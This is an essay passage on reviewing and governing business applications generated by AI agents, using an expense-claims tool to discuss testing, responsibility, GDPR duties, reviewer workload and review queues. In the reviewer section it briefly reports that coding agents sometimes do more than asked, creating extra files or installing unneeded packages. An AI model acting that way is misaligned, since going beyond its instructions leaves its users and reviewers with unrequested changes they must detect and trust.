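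Before opening the team tool, the second person in finance should use the expense policy to write down the results they expect. A colleague who starts with the author's test table will probably accept whatever the author misunderstood. IT can check, without knowing the policy, that one employee's account cannot fetch another's claims. The team's manager decides which details the tool needs, how long to keep receipts, and who looks after the tool when the author is away.

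The payment application can lose money even when nobody has it open. A developer should therefore trace every code path that leads to a payment and test for errors that must never happen, such as paying a rejected claim or paying an approved one twice because somebody pressed the button again. It would be safer still for the application only to prepare payments and for the company's existing payment system to release them after its usual checks. The analyst can still help by explaining the rules, but should not declare the application ready.

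Approval also has to apply to a specific version, because the next prompt can change what the reviewers approved. The Australian Signals Directorate calls for vulnerability testing before the first release, before every later release and periodically after that. Repeating the whole review for a new button label would be excessive, but the author cannot reliably say what a change affects. A request about deputies, for example, may also alter the application's second approval step. Software can compare the new version with the approved one and send any change to the application's approvals, access rules or payments to a reviewer.

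### Who is responsible when the author cannot judge the result

Microsoft assigns far more responsibility to the author. Its documents make makers who use Power Apps vibe "ultimately responsible" for validating that their applications meet functional, security and compliance requirements. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security likewise tells users that they remain responsible for validating the results, but it also notes that production-ready code still requires technical expertise. Authors who lack that expertise are therefore responsible for validation they cannot carry out.

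There is a reasonable case for this allocation. The analyst wrote the requirement for a second approval above €1,000, and Microsoft cannot know that this company wants one. Responsibility also gives people a reason to check. One developer in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* reviewed AI-generated code independently because they were accountable for it. Companies have also long expected the person who builds a spreadsheet to check its formulas.

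But that developer could read the code, and an incentive helps only people who can act on it. The participants in Virk and Liu's study missed most of the flaws even though they had been warned and could earn a bonus. Security is harder still, because authors cannot validate an application against rules they have never heard of, and Deng and colleagues traced more than half of the vulnerabilities in their audit to security rules that nobody had stated. Teaching thousands of authors to look for a missing access rule is also wasteful when the platform could make records private by default.

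The case for holding authors responsible is therefore convincing for how an application functions but weak for its security and compliance. In the expense example, the analyst can fairly be held responsible for describing the policy correctly and running the test claims. The platform's maker should be responsible for safe defaults and for checks that work as labelled. The employer should be responsible for the rest, including the decision to let this analyst publish. Microsoft's wording may be reasonable for dividing responsibility between a supplier and its customers, but an employer does not arrange any validation by passing the same sentence on to its analysts.

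Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For an expense application that an analyst builds at work, the controller is normally the employer. The employer must collect only the personal data it needs, delete what it no longer needs, and keep the rest secure. After learning of a breach, it generally has 72 hours to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

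In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the German company juris, that a data controller cannot avoid liability for damages merely by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake. The case concerned advertising sent to a customer who had objected to it, not generated software, but the same rule would presumably apply to an employer that blamed an analyst for exposing everyone's receipts.

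Generated applications can easily break these duties by accident. ISACA's *A new era of app development* warns that they may lack consent mechanisms, encryption, limits on the data they collect or clear limits on how long they keep it. For expense claims, consent matters less than retention, because an employer needs most of the data to pay people back. The SharePoint site that remained after an App Builder application was deleted illustrates the retention problem, since a company cannot delete records on time if it doesn't know where they are.

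### What a professional reviewer does and inherits

An application can be sent to a professional developer for review, but developers can review code in different ways. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, researchers watched 13 experienced developers working with agents in 2025 and surveyed 99 others. Nine of the 13 were working within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's output, and two rejected software packages that the agent tried to install. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

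If a company asks a developer to "have a look" at an application built in a programming framework the developer doesn't know, the developer may only run it, as the analyst has already done, but more carefully. The company should state whether it expects the reviewer to read the code, and which parts.

The developers in the study also worked in small steps, giving the agent a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. The two with plans of about 70 steps never ran more than six at once. Someone who reviews an analyst's finished application gets all the steps together, after the agent has made every decision. Eight of the 13 developers also mentioned that agents might do more than they were asked, for example by creating extra files or installing packages that the program didn't need. The reviewer gets these additions too, and has to work out whether a strange piece of code serves a business rule or has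 no purpose. Judging by Deng and colleagues' audit, the application will probably have some security faults as well.

The reviewer lacks knowledge of the business. A developer can see that the code compares the total with 10,000 but has no reason to think that the number should be 1,000. In the survey, 15 developers called agents unsuitable for business logic or tasks that need specialist knowledge, and only two called them suitable. All 12 who mentioned prototypes were positive about using agents for them. The researchers had recruited people likely to be enthusiastic about AI, so the doubts probably did not come from sceptics. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but someone still has to give them the company's policy.

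In the expense example, the developer and the analyst could go through the code together. The developer states each rule as the program applies it ("claims above €10,000 go to finance"), and the analyst accepts or rejects it. The analyst is again judging a plain-language explanation, but from someone who has read the code and can answer questions about it. For a small application this might take an hour, and they would probably find the wrong limit in the first ten minutes.

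The analyst can save the reviewer time by handing over the original description, the accepted plan, the test claims with their expected results, and a list of known faults. Some app-building tools make a handover difficult. Makers using App Builder had no code to pass on. Power Apps vibe let them export the code, but Microsoft explains that if a developer edited it elsewhere and republished it, this created a new application with no connection to the original plan.

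The company therefore has to decide who will maintain the application after the review. If the developer takes over, the analyst has to ask the developer for every later change. If the developer only reports faults, the analyst's agent has to repair them, and somebody has to check the repairs for regressions. An AI reviewer could do part of that checking, but the Australian Signals Directorate wants such tools to supplement conventional testing, with skilled people validating everything the tools find.

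### Queues and employees who avoid them

Reviews take time, and the waiting can take far longer than the work. Suppose one reviewer can check an average of five applications a week, while new ones arrive at random. Under the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to the end of the review is:

**time in weeks = 1 / (applications the reviewer can check per week − applications that arrive per week)**

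If 4.8 applications arrive each week and the reviewer can handle five, an application spends an average of 1 / (5 − 4.8), or five weeks, waiting and being reviewed. If a third are prototypes that need no review, only 3.2 arrive, and the average falls to just under four days. The numbers are invented, and real reviews vary in other ways, but the example shows why exempting harmless applications helps everyone else in the queue so much, and why a company should not plan to keep its reviewer busy all the time.

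Some employees will look for a way around a five-week wait for an application that took ten minutes to generate. Switching off a Microsoft agent does not stop an analyst from opening Lovable or Replit in a browser and uploading a spreadsheet of claims. The resulting application can end up public, like the company applications that Red Access found. An employer can block those sites on its own computers, but new application builders keep appearing and employees can use their computers at home.

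If only applications with personal data need approval, some authors will avoid review by describing a table of names and hotel bills as "travel statistics". It is therefore better to base the review requirement on something the platform can detect, such as sharing or a connection to a real table, than on the author's answers on a form.

The more harm a fault could do, the more review is worth the delay. Suppose the payment system handles 4,000 claims a month, averaging €300 each, and a fault pays 1% of them twice. The company loses €12,000 a month until someone notices. If a 20-hour review costs €2,000 and finds the fault, it pays for itself in about five days. The team tool handles 60 claims a month and cannot make payments. Even if it could, the same fault would lose the company about €180 a month, too little to justify the full review on money alone. But this calculation leaves out the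 harm to an employee whose colleagues read a pharmacy receipt, so the team tool still needs the check of its access rules, which takes IT perhaps an hour.

Companies also have applications that employees built before any of these limits existed. The employee who built an application is often the only person who knows it exists, so an employer that threatens punishment will learn of few of them. It would do better to offer a review without penalties, starting with the applications that hold real personal data.
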